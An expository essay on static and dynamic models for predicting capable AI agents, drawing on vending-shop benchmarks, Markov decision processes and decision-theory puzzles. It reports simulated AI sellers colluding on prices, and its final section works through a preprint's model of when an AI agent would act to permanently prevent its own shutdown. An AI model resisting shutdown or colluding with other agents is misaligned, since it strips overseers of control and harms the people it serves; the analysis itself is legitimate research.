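# Static and dynamic models of what a capable AI agent will do

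## What a model of an agent's behaviour predicts, and what a static one leaves out

A model of an agent's behaviour is a simplified description that can be used to predict what the agent will do. An agent, in this literature, is any system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. An agent is capable if it chooses its actions well enough for an observer to predict them from its goals and options. A static model leaves out time. The modeller takes the options, outcomes and preferences as given, and the agent makes one choice. In a dynamic model, what happens at one moment changes what is possible, known or wanted later. Decision theorists, control engineers, game theorists and AI researchers all use the terms "static" and "dynamic", but with several different meanings.

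Suppose an AI agent runs a small shop for a year. Each morning it reads yesterday's sales, the stock levels and the bank balance, then orders goods and sets prices before the shop opens. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes a real shop of this kind, Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent named Luna decides what to sell and at what price. Most measurements, though, come from simulations. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language-model agents a simulated vending machine to run and found that performance often deteriorated over long runs, although every sub-task was very simple. The successor test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year, adds hostile suppliers and late deliveries, and scores the agent on its final money balance. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) put a single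 agent in charge of 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days.

Predicting an agent's next action, such as how much lemonade the shop agent will order this morning, takes detailed knowledge of the present and hardly any of the future. On day 170 of one of Shi and colleagues' runs, an agent built on the model Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites in 49 transfers, and the simulator rejected all of them because the warehouse was short of those products. The agent had seen the warehouse total of 4,701 units but apparently had not checked the stock of each product. A forecaster who knew what the agent had read that morning might have predicted this, but a sound model of the business as a whole would not have been enough.

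The question may instead concern the agent's standing rule. In another Kimi K3 run, the agent ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, though some of them sold nothing in that period. After two or three of these orders, an observer could have forecast the next without looking at the shelves.

A lender might care less about either than about the shop's usual condition, such as how often the shelves are bare. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the agent, machines stood empty on 25.21% of site-days (one site on one day). A model that gets this frequency right may not help predict whether a given machine will be empty next Tuesday. The frequency also leaves out the order of events, which matters to anyone who wants to know how the business changes over the year. Kimi K3's assets grew early and then stagnated, and across all five models tested, daily asset growth was lower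 in days 136–165 than in days 16–45 in 13 of 15 runs. Shi and colleagues caution that stock and conditions differed between the two periods, so the comparison cannot show whether experience made the agents' decisions better or worse. Even so, a forecaster who extended the early growth rate to day 180 would probably have overestimated later assets.

### The parts of a planning model

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine-learning textbook, describe a household's supply of breakfast cereal with an equation that serves equally well for the shop's lemonade:

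X(t+1) = X(t) + U(t) − W(t)

Here X(t) is the number of bottles in stock on the morning of day t, U(t) is the number the agent orders, and W(t) is the number customers buy, which varies at random. For now, we assume that orders arrive immediately. X is the state and U is the action.

The state has to contain everything about the present that affects what happens next. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, call this requirement the Markov property. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the future depends on the present state and action, "not on the full history". When deliveries take time, a stock count alone is not enough. If there are ten bottles on the shelf, what happens next depends on whether a van is bringing a hundred more. Orders take three days in Shi and colleagues' simulation, so their state includes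 outstanding orders, along with the date, the cash, the stock, the goods and prices in each machine, and the conditions that govern demand. The agent cannot see the conditions that govern demand, so it has to infer demand from sales, which understate it whenever a machine runs out.

An action is anything the agent can choose at a step, which here means orders and prices. A reward is a number the modeller assigns to each step, such as the day's profit, and the agent in the model acts to make the total large. Small differences in the reward change the behaviour we should expect. Vending-Bench 2 counts only money, so bottles left over on the last evening are worth nothing and a capable agent has a reason to run down its stock. Shi and colleagues value unexpired stock at what it cost, which removes most of that reason.

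A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet, for instance "whenever fewer than 20 bottles remain, order enough to bring the stock to 100". A fixed plan, such as "order 20 bottles every day", is cruder because it doesn't adjust to what customers buy. Hardt and Recht look for the best policy rather than the best list of actions because a policy lets the agent observe the state before each step and keep correcting for chance.

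The discount factor, γ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, on a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The agent maximises the expected value of R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + …, where R(t) is the reward on day t. If γ is 0.99 per day, a dollar of profit a hundred days away counts for about 37 cents today, and a dollar at the end of the year for less than 3 cents. A score that counts only the final balance does not discount rewards in this way. It gives the same weight to dollars earned in the first week and the last, and none to anything after the last day.

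A Markov decision process is a planning model made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. In manageable cases, standard algorithms can compute a best policy for it.

### Senses of "static"

A Markov decision process of a shop is dynamic by the definition at the start, since today's order changes tomorrow's stock. But the shop is also static in several respects, and a claim that holds in one respect often fails in another.

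The plainest sense is one choice made once. If the shop sells bread that is stale by evening, tomorrow starts afresh whatever the agent ordered today, and each morning's order is a separate problem: weigh the loss on an unsold loaf against the profit lost on a missing one. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. Lemonade keeps, so too large an order today means a smaller one tomorrow, and a model with a single choice leaves that link out. The omission need not be costly. Shi and colleagues compared their agents with a simple rule-based program that sets its stock targets with the newsvendor formula, updates them from the last 30 days of demand and restocks weekly. Unsold stock does carry over in their simulation, and the program still finished with about 211,000 yuan, more than four of the five AI agents averaged. (They ran each agent three times, in one simulated world.)

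A policy can also be static while the state it responds to changes. Hardt and Recht show that, for a system with unchanging linear dynamics and quadratic costs and a very long horizon, the best action is a fixed linear function of the current state. They call this rule "static" feedback. A shop agent that always tops the lemonade up to 100 bottles has a static policy in the same sense, even if it orders 12 bottles one day and 40 the next. A model with a fixed policy leaves out changes to the policy itself, whether the agent learns or its owner alters it. Such a model would have been a fair approximation, at least for a while, of an agent built on GLM-5.3-Flash. On day 163 the simulator rejected four of the agent's transfers, each for four units of a product of which only three remained, and the agent then sent those three units to one site. On day 168 it made the same four impossible requests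 and corrected them in the same way.

A static model of the shopkeeping agent in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), based on the agent's first few months, would have predicted far more generosity than it later showed. Anthropic ran the office shop first on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and later on Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. Along the way it rewrote the agent's instructions and gave it new tools, including a permanent view of what each item had cost. It also added a second agent to manage the shopkeeper, after which discounts fell by about 80%.

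An environment is stationary when its rules stay the same. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) gives the usual definition, which is that the transition and reward functions do not change over time. A stationary model therefore leaves out changes such as a competitor opening across the street. The agent's policy can still change, and Hardt and Recht point out that with a fixed end date, the best policy differs from step to step. For example, an agent that Vending-Bench 2 scores on its final cash should stop reordering in the last week, even if customers are buying lemonade exactly as they did in June.

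A modeller can often keep a model stationary despite seasonal changes by adding variables to the state. Lemonade sales rise and fall over the year, but the rule that it sells better on hot days stays the same. Shi and colleagues include the date in their state and use a fixed rule for how demand responds to temperature, rain and holidays. This approach fails when nobody can write the rule down in advance. Anthropic's staff, for example, grew tired of pressing the shopkeeper for deals and moved on to other tricks, a change that nobody could have predicted from the date.

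A steady state is one that the agent's actions keep unchanged. For example, if an agent that stocks a shop orders as many bottles as customers buy, the count each morning stays the same, even though goods and money keep flowing through the shop. A description of the steady state leaves out how the shop got there from empty shelves.

Russell and Norvig's widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) defines the distinction differently. It calls an environment dynamic if it can change while the agent is deliberating, and static otherwise. Taxi driving is dynamic. Chess without a clock is static, even though every move affects the rest of the game. Chess with a clock is "semidynamic", because the position stays the same while the player deliberates but the player's score falls. A robot that picks parts one at a time has a dynamic environment, even though each decision has no bearing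 on the next, because the parts keep moving while it deliberates. Shi and colleagues' simulation is static by this definition, because although stock and demand change from day to day, each day ends only when the agent closes it, however long it has deliberated.

A model that assumes nothing changes while the agent thinks leaves out the effects of the time thinking takes. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, objected that researchers often use Markov decision processes as if the state did not change during action selection, which suits board games but fails where events continue while the agent chooses. The same assumption is common in the training of language-model agents. According to *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), it works well for coding and most computer use, where nothing happens until the agent acts. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*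 (2025) tested DeepSeek models in settings where the assumption fails, measuring time by the amount of text an agent produced. Quick reaction and long planning both fell short. A system that ran the two side by side did better, and its advantage grew as time became tighter. The shop agent would face this kind of time limit on a morning when a supplier's offer expires at noon.

Finally, a static model can treat competition as a game played once. If a rival opens next door, the agent's best price depends on the rival's price. If the two shops set prices for only one day, neither has a reason to keep a promise about them. Over a year, each can respond to the other's undercutting the next day, which a one-shot model leaves out. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing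 machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A one-shot model can account for the undercutting, but the attempt to agree on a minimum makes more sense between sellers who expect to meet again. Even if the rules of such a contest stayed the same every day, prices would still change because each seller can respond to what the others did the day before.

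### Judging a simplification by its error

A more realistic model of the shop is not always more useful, because a simplification matters only as much as the error it causes in the quantity someone asked for. Shi and colleagues fitted their demand model to earlier records only, then tested it on eight weeks of real sales from 67 machines. Simulated total sales came within 0.7% of the real total. For single machines in single weeks, the absolute errors added up to 47% of sales, compared with 56% when each machine's average from the preceding four weeks was carried forward. The total was much more accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel. An accountant could therefore use the model to forecast the company's revenue, but a driver could not rely on it to decide whether the office machine needs a visit on Thursday.

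A model can also be useful for choosing actions even if it is too inaccurate for forecasting. Hardt and Recht discuss model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. This often works with an inaccurate model because the controller corrects its plan after each observation. Someone who must predict in January what the shop will look like in December can't make such corrections.

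The same mistake about demand can be harmless or serious, depending on how the agent restocks and which quantity is forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes that customers want 20 bottles of lemonade a day when they actually want 21, and the shop starts with 100. If the agent tops the stock up to 100 every morning, the forecast of the stock after each top-up is exactly right all year, but the forecast of yearly sales is 365 bottles too low, an error of about 5%. If the agent instead orders 20 bottles every day, the stock falls by one bottle a day and runs out after 100 days, when the forecaster still expects 100. Yearly sales are then only 100 bottles above the forecast, an error of just over 1%, because the shop can sell only its starting stock and the 20 bottles it orders each day.

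## Treating a whole course of action as one choice

The most extreme way to remove time from a model is to assume that the agent picks a complete policy at the start and then carries it out. All its later actions follow from that choice, so the modeller only has to work out which policy the agent would pick.

Decision theorists usually draw a problem that unfolds over time as a tree, which they call the extensive form. The agent chooses at some branching points, chance determines the branch at others, and every path ends in a payoff. The normal form lists every complete policy, with the probabilities of the payoffs it leads to. Suppose the shop agent orders either a little or a lot of lemonade on Monday, learns on Tuesday whether the week will be hot or cold, and then orders a little or a lot again. The tree has one choice point on Monday and four on Tuesday, one for each combination of Monday's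 order and the weather. With two options at each of the five, the normal form contains 2⁵ = 32 policies. Many of these differ only in what the agent would do after a Monday order that it never places. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) note in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* that the standard definition of a strategy requires such unused instructions. Leaving them out reduces the 32 policies to eight.

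Choosing the whole policy in advance often costs nothing, because the policy already covers both kinds of weather. For a given Monday order, the expected value of a policy is

P(hot) × (value of its order for hot weather) + P(cold) × (value of its order for cold weather)

A different order for hot weather changes only the first term. The policy that is best on Monday therefore contains the order that will look best on Tuesday, whatever the weather, so an agent that reconsiders on Tuesday has no reason to change anything. Piccione and Rubinstein show more generally that if an agent has perfect recall, meaning that it remembers everything it has observed and done, an optimal strategy stays optimal while the agent carries it out, and it makes no difference whether one models the problem piece by piece or whole. The result also requires the agent to value a policy by its expected utility, which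 is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

### An argument for leaving time out

The case for predicting capable agents in this way rests on four premises. Modellers often assume them separately, but none of the authors discussed here defends them as a set, so the argument is a reconstruction.

A capable agent has already learned what matters for its task, thinks fast compared with its surroundings, and keeps to its plans. It also foresees how its situation may change, so its policy already contains a response to each change. If all of this is true, nothing that happens after the start alters the policy, and a model that only identifies the best policy will predict what the agent does.

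The first premise can still hold when an agent learns, because a policy can include "stock the new iced tea for a week and reorder if it sells", which plans for either result of the trial. The premise fails when experience changes the agent's behaviour in a way nobody could have written into the plan, such as when the agent works out a better way to set prices. It also fails when the owner replaces the underlying model, as Anthropic did with its office shopkeeper.

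The premise about speed is false whenever an opportunity disappears before the agent has decided. It is also doubtful for any agent that postpones some of its thinking because working out every contingency in advance would take too long. Foresight fails when the world changes in a way the agent had not considered, as when Anthropic's staff tried new tricks on the shopkeeper. An agent breaks its plans if it later prefers something else even though nothing unexpected has happened. Some forms of discounting cause such reversals, but reversals can also occur without discounting.

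John Wentworth and Abram Demski, who both work in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, have argued over how far a timeless picture can account for embedded agency, the situation of an agent that is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes such agents as having to use models that fit inside the world they model, and to reason about themselves as physical systems with modifiable parts. Wentworth discusses his plan for understanding agency through abstraction in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022).

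In an online exchange, Wentworth described the simplest embedded agent as a finite circuit that takes in information, calculates, and outputs a single decision. He proposed understanding these one-shot agents before the processes that produce them, and he doubted that anyone would get far in the opposite order. As he pointed out, people recognised that cats pursue goals long before anyone knew about evolution.

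Demski agreed that it can be easier to explore a point in a static framework first. But he objected that a static theory leaves out how the agent came to face a decision and how it learns to act. An agent with limited computing power cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows, so in his view we should expect its decisions to tend to improve, but not expect any single one to be correct. He applied this to timeless decision theory and to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it observed anything. He wrote that both are interesting largely because they keep an agent consistent over time, but that both ultimately fail in large part because they are static.

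Wentworth and Demski disagreed mainly about where research should start, which is a separate question from forecasting. In forecasting, the cat example supports a static model of an animal whose habits have settled. Demski replied that cats don't get everything right on the first try, and a forecaster who applied the same model to a kitten would often be wrong.

### A gamble that loses its appeal

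Even an agent that has nothing left to learn may not keep to its plans. In the first stage of a two-stage game, the player has a 75% chance of leaving with nothing. Otherwise the player goes on to the second stage and chooses between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. At the start, a plan to gamble gives a 20% chance of 4,000, and a plan to take the sure sum gives a 25% chance of 3,000. Many people prefer the plan to gamble, because 20% and 25% seem close and 4,000 is more than 3,000. If they reach the second stage, they compare an 80% chance with a certainty, and many of them then prefer the certainty.

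Expected utility theory rules this combination out. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, a player prefers the gamble at the start when

0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000)

Dividing both sides by 0.25 gives 0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which is the condition for gambling on arrival. The two conditions are equivalent however cautious the player is.

Real preferences often break the rule. In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) gave participants hypothetical choices. About 53% preferred an 80% chance of £12 to £8 for certain. When both chances were divided by twenty, 88% preferred a 4% chance of £12 to a 5% chance of £8. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect.

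A player with such preferences can be naive, sophisticated or resolute, terms that the economist Peter Hammond and the philosopher Edward McClennen helped to establish. A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will keep to it. She plans to gamble and then takes the 3,000. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and plans around it. She expects to take the 3,000, so the gamble is available to her only if she can bind herself to it in advance, and she might pay to do so. A resolute chooser plans to gamble and then does so because she planned to.

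A one-choice model correctly predicts the resolute chooser's behaviour. It also predicts the naive chooser's announced plan, but not her action. To predict the sophisticated chooser's behaviour, the modeller must first exclude every policy she would abandon along the way. The sophisticated and naive choosers both take the 3,000, so an observer who sees only the final choice can't tell them apart, but offering them a binding commitment would reveal the difference.

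Theorists have replied to this case in opposite ways. Hammond held that a choice should depend only on the consequences still ahead. Someone who accepts this principle and also wants to keep to her plans has to give up the common ratio preferences, which brings her back to expected utility. The economist Mark Machina rejected the principle and kept the preferences. On his view, as Cubitt and colleagues explain it, the risk that a player ran in the first stage still counts after she has survived it. She therefore continues to compare a 20% chance of 4,000 with a 25% chance of 3,000, and gambles as planned. Her behaviour matches McClennen's resolute choice and the normal form.

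Cubitt and colleagues tested with real money whether people who arrive at such a choice look back. They offered 48 people a choice between £8 and an 80% chance of £14. Another 329 people first faced a 75% risk of leaving with nothing, and 96 of them got through to the same choice. Half of these 96 gambled, compared with 56% of the people who were offered the choice outright, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers asked the 144 people who made a choice for their reasons, only 4 mentioned the past. Judging by the questionnaire, far more than half of the 96 would have gambled if they had still been weighing the whole tree, as Machina proposed. But the researchers did not ask anyone for a plan beforehand, so the result shows how people choose on arrival, not how many of them changed their minds.

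Other work deals more directly with broken plans. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, also used real money and found violations of timing independence, which is roughly the principle that it should not matter whether a person commits before the chance event or chooses after it. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, compared people's plans with their later decisions, using both experiments and brokerage data. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but they stopped early after gains and kept taking risks after losses. More of them accepted a risk when they could commit to their original plan, so some probably expected not to keep to it otherwise.

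Experiments have produced different estimates of how common each type of chooser is. Hey and Lotito found that most people in their experiment were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and that very few were sophisticated. In *Dynamic decision making*, Hey and Panaccione (2011) asked people to divide a sum of money in two successive decisions with a chance event between them, and classified a majority as resolute and rather few as naive. The mix probably depends on the task, and none of these experiments tested AI agents.

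A naive agent can be led into trades that lose money, which is a general reason to expect a capable agent not to be naive. Suppose a naive player holds a ticket that pays 3,000 if she survives the first stage. A trader offers to exchange it, for a small fee, for a ticket that would give her the 80% chance of 4,000 instead, and she accepts. If she survives, the trader offers to reverse the exchange for another small fee, and she accepts again. She now has her original ticket and has paid two fees. A sophisticated player would refuse the first exchange, and a resolute player would refuse the second. Such losses give an agent, or whoever trains it, a reason to get rid of naivety, but they do not show that the agent will end up resolute, as the one-choice model requires.

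### The absent-minded driver

The lottery causes trouble because the player's preferences do not fit expected utility theory. In an example by Piccione and Rubinstein, the preferences do fit the theory, and the trouble comes from memory. A driver has to take the second of two motorway exits to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

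A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so his expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose he follows that plan and comes to an exit. On such trips he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so out of every five arrivals, three are at the first. He therefore believes with probability 0.6 that he is at the first exit. He considers a new probability q of continuing, to apply now and at any later exit. At the first exit it would bring him 4q − 3q², as before. At the second it would bring q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − 3q. Weighting the two by 0.6 and 0.4 gives

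1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q²

This is highest at q = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 at the original 2/3, so by this calculation he should switch. But a driver who used 1/3 on every trip would average 1, which is less than the 4/3 he could expect from his original plan. The same reasoning would also lead him to switch again. A driver who uses 1/3 is at the first exit 75% of the time that he is at any exit, and with a belief of 0.75 the calculation gives 1/2. He has no reason to switch only if his probability of continuing is already 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

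In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit controls only what he does there, so he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 there. If he exits now, he has a 40% chance of getting home, for an expected payoff of 1.6. If he continues, there is a 60% chance that he was at the first exit, with an average payoff of 2 still ahead, and a 40% chance that he was at the second and will end up at the motel. His expected payoff is again 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

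Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, proposes redrawing the problem so that the agent never meets the same decision point twice on one path. The driver then becomes two agents with the same interests, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. In the only equilibrium where both agents act alike, they follow the driver's original plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that both solutions depend on assuming that the driver has no control over his later behaviour. They ask why he should think that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances a few miles on. They also point out that the two-agent game has another equilibrium, in which one agent exits and the other continues, with an expected payoff of 2 that the driver in the original problem cannot achieve. They accept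 that committing to the original plan is the right rule, but they have no firm view on how to resolve the conflict.

### Agents without memory and agents with copies

An AI agent can face the same problem as the absent-minded driver. Suppose a company uses an agent to handle refund requests, clears its memory after every session, and keeps no record of how often a request has come up. A refund in the first session is premature and worth 0. A refund in the second session is worth 4. If the agent refuses twice, the request goes to a member of staff, which is worth 1. The best policy is to grant the refund with probability 1/3 in each session.

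Whether the agent will do so depends on how it reasons. If it carries out a policy the company worked out beforehand, or treats each session as controlling only itself, a forecaster should expect refunds in a third of sessions. If it reasons afresh each time, assuming that whatever it decides will hold in the other session too, and settles on the one rule that this reasoning leaves unchanged, the forecaster should expect refunds in five ninths of sessions. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a similar conflict in which a program computes the driver's strategy at each exit and then offers him the chance to replace it with a fixed rule. If the program gives the best plan, the driver will calculate that some of the replacements are better.

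Identical copies that run side by side have a related difficulty. Piccione and Rubinstein mention the mathematician John Isbell's older interpretation, in which the forgetful decision maker is an organisation whose members share interests but cannot communicate well, so they all work from the same simple instructions. Suppose two copies of the shop agent receive the same low-stock alert, neither can see whether the other has ordered, and the shop needs exactly one order. Under any rule without randomness, either both copies order or neither does. If each tosses a coin, the shop gets exactly one order half the time. An agent that can always tell its situations apart never needs to randomise, because some policy without randomness is at least as good as any policy with it.

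A small amount of memory removes these problems. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver has no external aid, but if he could make a tally mark on the dashboard at the first exit, he would get home every time. Similarly, a shared order log lets the second copy of the shop agent see that the first has already bought the lemonade.

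## Building a stationary planning model and checking that it holds

An agent that can see everything relevant about its situation, as the second shop agent can with a shared order log, can act well using a rule that depends only on the current state. To work out that rule with a stationary planning model, the modeller assumes that the world works the same way every day, computes the best action for each state once, and predicts that the agent will take that action whenever it is in that state.

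### Writing the model down and solving it

Suppose the shop's drinks fridge is either working or faulty each morning, and the agent can either trade as usual or close for the day to repair it. (Hardt and Recht describe a similar machine with ten levels of wear, where a repair restores the best one.) The modeller has to list four things:

- The states are "working" and "faulty".
- The actions are "trade" and "repair".
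- The transitions are the chances of moving between states. If the agent trades with a working fridge, the fridge has a 20% chance of being faulty the next morning. A faulty fridge stays faulty until the agent repairs it, and it always works on the morning after a repair.
- The rewards are $100 for a day's trading with a working fridge, $40 with a faulty one, and a loss of $50 for a day spent on a repair.

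The discount factor γ is 0.9 per day, which is low for a shop but keeps the numbers small.

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted total of all rewards from that state onwards, if the agent acts as well as it can. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and Σ adds up over all possible next states. In other words, a state is worth today's reward plus γ times the expected value of tomorrow's state, for whichever action makes that sum largest. Repairing a working fridge never pays in this example, so the equation becomes

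V(working) = 100 + 0.9 × [0.8 V(working) + 0.2 V(faulty)]

V(faulty) = the larger of 40 + 0.9 V(faulty) and −50 + 0.9 V(working)

The unknown values appear on both sides. To solve the equation by value iteration, the modeller puts any guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. Starting from zero gives these values, in dollars:

| Round | Working | Faulty | Best action when faulty |
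|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | Trade |
| 2 | 179 | 76 | Trade |
| 3 | 243 | 111 | Repair |
| 4 | 295 | 168 | Repair |
| 5 | 343 | 215 | Repair |
| Limit | 771 | 644 | Repair |

The guesses always approach the correct values. Suppose two people start with guesses that differ by at most $100 in any state. Both use the same rewards and probabilities, so their totals for an action can differ only through the value of the next state, which each multiplies by 0.9. Their totals for every action therefore differ by at most $90, and so do their highest totals. Now suppose one of them started with the correct values. A round leaves those values unchanged because they already satisfy the equation, so the other person's largest error shrinks from at most $100 to at most $90.

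Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by γ or less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) call this property contraction. After k rounds the largest error is at most γᵏ times its starting size. In the fridge example, 64 rounds guarantee that every value is within a dollar of the truth. The calculation is slower for a more patient agent, which has a higher γ. Cutting the error to a tenth takes at most 22 rounds when γ is 0.9 and at most about 230 when γ is 0.99. The best action often settles long before the values do, as it does here in the third round, so a modeller who only wants to know what the agent will do can usually stop early.

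The alternative would be to compare every policy with every other. If the shop can hold from 0 to 100 bottles of lemonade and the agent can order from 0 to 100, there are 101¹⁰¹ policies that assign one order to each stock level, a number with more than 200 digits. *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes from RL Theory, points out that methods based on the values of states avoid this exponential growth. Their running time is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and 1/(1 − γ).

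### When a stationary policy is as good as any other

The fridge policy doesn't depend on the date or on anything that happened before this morning. An agent could follow a more elaborate policy, such as repairing the fridge only when it is faulty for the second morning in a row. RL Theory proves that such policies bring no advantage if there are finitely many states and actions, the rules and rewards stay the same, γ is below 1, and the process has no end date.

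The proof uses a count of how often the agent will take each action in each state, with a visit t days from now given the weight γᵗ. Multiplying these counts by the rewards and adding the results gives the value of the policy. For any policy and any starting state, there is a memoryless policy with the same counts, and therefore the same value. For example, an agent that waits until the second faulty morning to repair a fridge earns no more than one that repairs it with a suitable fixed probability each faulty morning, and the best memoryless policy is at least as good as either.

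Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, reaches a similar result from assumptions about preferences. The agent ranks "prospects", each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. Pitis assumes that the ranking does not depend on the date or on how the agent came to be in the state, and adds seven axioms. Four are those of expected utility theory, including independence, the axiom that people with common ratio preferences violate. The other three concern planning:

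- If two policies lead to identical behaviour from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them, even if they differ in instructions that it would never use.
- The agent is dynamically consistent. It ranks plans for tomorrow the same way before and after it takes today's action.
- The distant future matters less and less. If the agent follows one plan for n steps and then switches to another, the value approaches that of never switching as n grows.

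Under these axioms, if any policy is optimal, some stationary policy is too. An agent with an optimal policy could use its first-day rule today and restart the whole policy tomorrow. Tomorrow, restarting will be at least as good as continuing, because the policy is optimal from every state and the agent's preferences don't depend on the date. By dynamic consistency, the agent also regards the plan to restart as at least as good today. Repeating the argument shows that the agent can use the first-day rule for any number of days before restarting and do no worse. The last axiom extends this to the limit, in which the agent uses that rule forever.

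The axioms do not require a single fixed γ. Pitis describes an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back. The agent's preferences satisfy all seven axioms, yet a three-state model with a fixed γ puts two of the paths in the wrong order, whatever γ is. A modeller can still choose rewards so that a fixed-γ model has the same best policy as the agent and gives it the same value. But the model may rank the inferior policies differently, so a model that predicted the agent perfectly could fail once the agent's favourite option became unavailable.

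### Why an end date matters

A fixed end date breaks the assumption that preferences are independent of the date, as the table of values for the fridge also shows. Because value iteration started from zero, the values after n rounds are those for a shop that closes for good after n days. With two days left, the agent should keep trading with a faulty fridge, because a repair would cost more than it could bring in. With three days left, it should repair the fridge, even though the fridge and the customers are the same.

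How much the date matters depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. In a year-long model of the fridge, the stationary policy gives the right action on every day except the last two. The forecaster therefore needs the date to predict how the agent will leave the shop on its final evening, but not to predict how often it calls out a repairer over the year.

In other tasks, the time left matters throughout. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues trained agents to drive past a slow queue of cars to an exit nine slots ahead before time ran out. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward, but a 10% chance of a crash that ends the run. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit and stays where it is if it neither advances nor crashes. With one step left, the agent should overtake,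 since 80% is better than 50%. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue and overtake only if that fails, which gives a 90% chance of success, compared with 88% for overtaking at once. Pardo and colleagues found that agents that could observe the remaining time learned to adjust how much risk they took, while those that couldn't learned various fixed mixtures of staying and overtaking, which were worse. In another task, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop as far as it can, and the agents that knew the time learned to throw themselves forward and fall just before the end.

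An uncertain end date doesn't always cause the same problem. If the process has the same chance of ending at every step, how much longer the agent is likely to run doesn't depend on how long it has already run. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) notes that ordinary discounting over an endless future can be read this way, as a process that stops at a random time.

### A stationary model of shutdown

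The preprint *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) applies a stationary model to an AI system that people might shut down. At each step under human control, the agent earns a reward r, and people shut it down with probability p. After a shutdown it earns nothing more. The agent can also take an action that permanently ends the risk of shutdown. The action always succeeds, but the agent incurs a penalty C and earns no reward in that step.

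The Bellman equation gives the value of each course. An agent that never acts receives r now and is still running at the next step with probability 1 − p, when it faces the same situation again:

V(never) = r + γ(1 − p) V(never), so V(never) = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

An agent that acts now pays C and then earns r at every later step:

V(now) = −C + γr / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, never acting is worth about 50.25r and acting now is worth 99r − C, so the action is worth taking if C is below about 48.75r, or almost 49 steps of reward. With γ = 0.9 and the same p, never acting is worth about 9.17r and acting now is worth 9r − C, so the action is not worth taking even if C is zero. Saklakov calculates that with p = 0.01 and C = 0, acting is better only if γ is above about 0.91. Saklakov represents an aligned agent, one whose goals match human interests, by making C larger than any possible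 gain, so it never acts. For other agents, Saklakov cites theorems on power-seeking to argue that nearly all would act sooner or later, but in this model whether they act depends on γ, p and C.

The threshold of 0.91 comes entirely from the assumption that the agent loses a step's reward when it acts. If the agent kept that reward, acting would be worth r/(1 − γ), or 10r at γ = 0.9, and would be better than not acting for any γ above zero as long as p is positive. A forecast of whether an impatient agent would resist shutdown therefore depends on a small detail of the set-up. The detail matters much less at γ = 0.99, where one step's reward is small compared with a gap of almost 49r.

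### Now or never

An agent in this model either acts at the first step or never acts. Suppose it considers waiting one step and acting then. This is worth r + γ(1 − p)V(now), and the advantage over acting at once is

[1 − γ(1 − p)] × [V(never) − V(now)]

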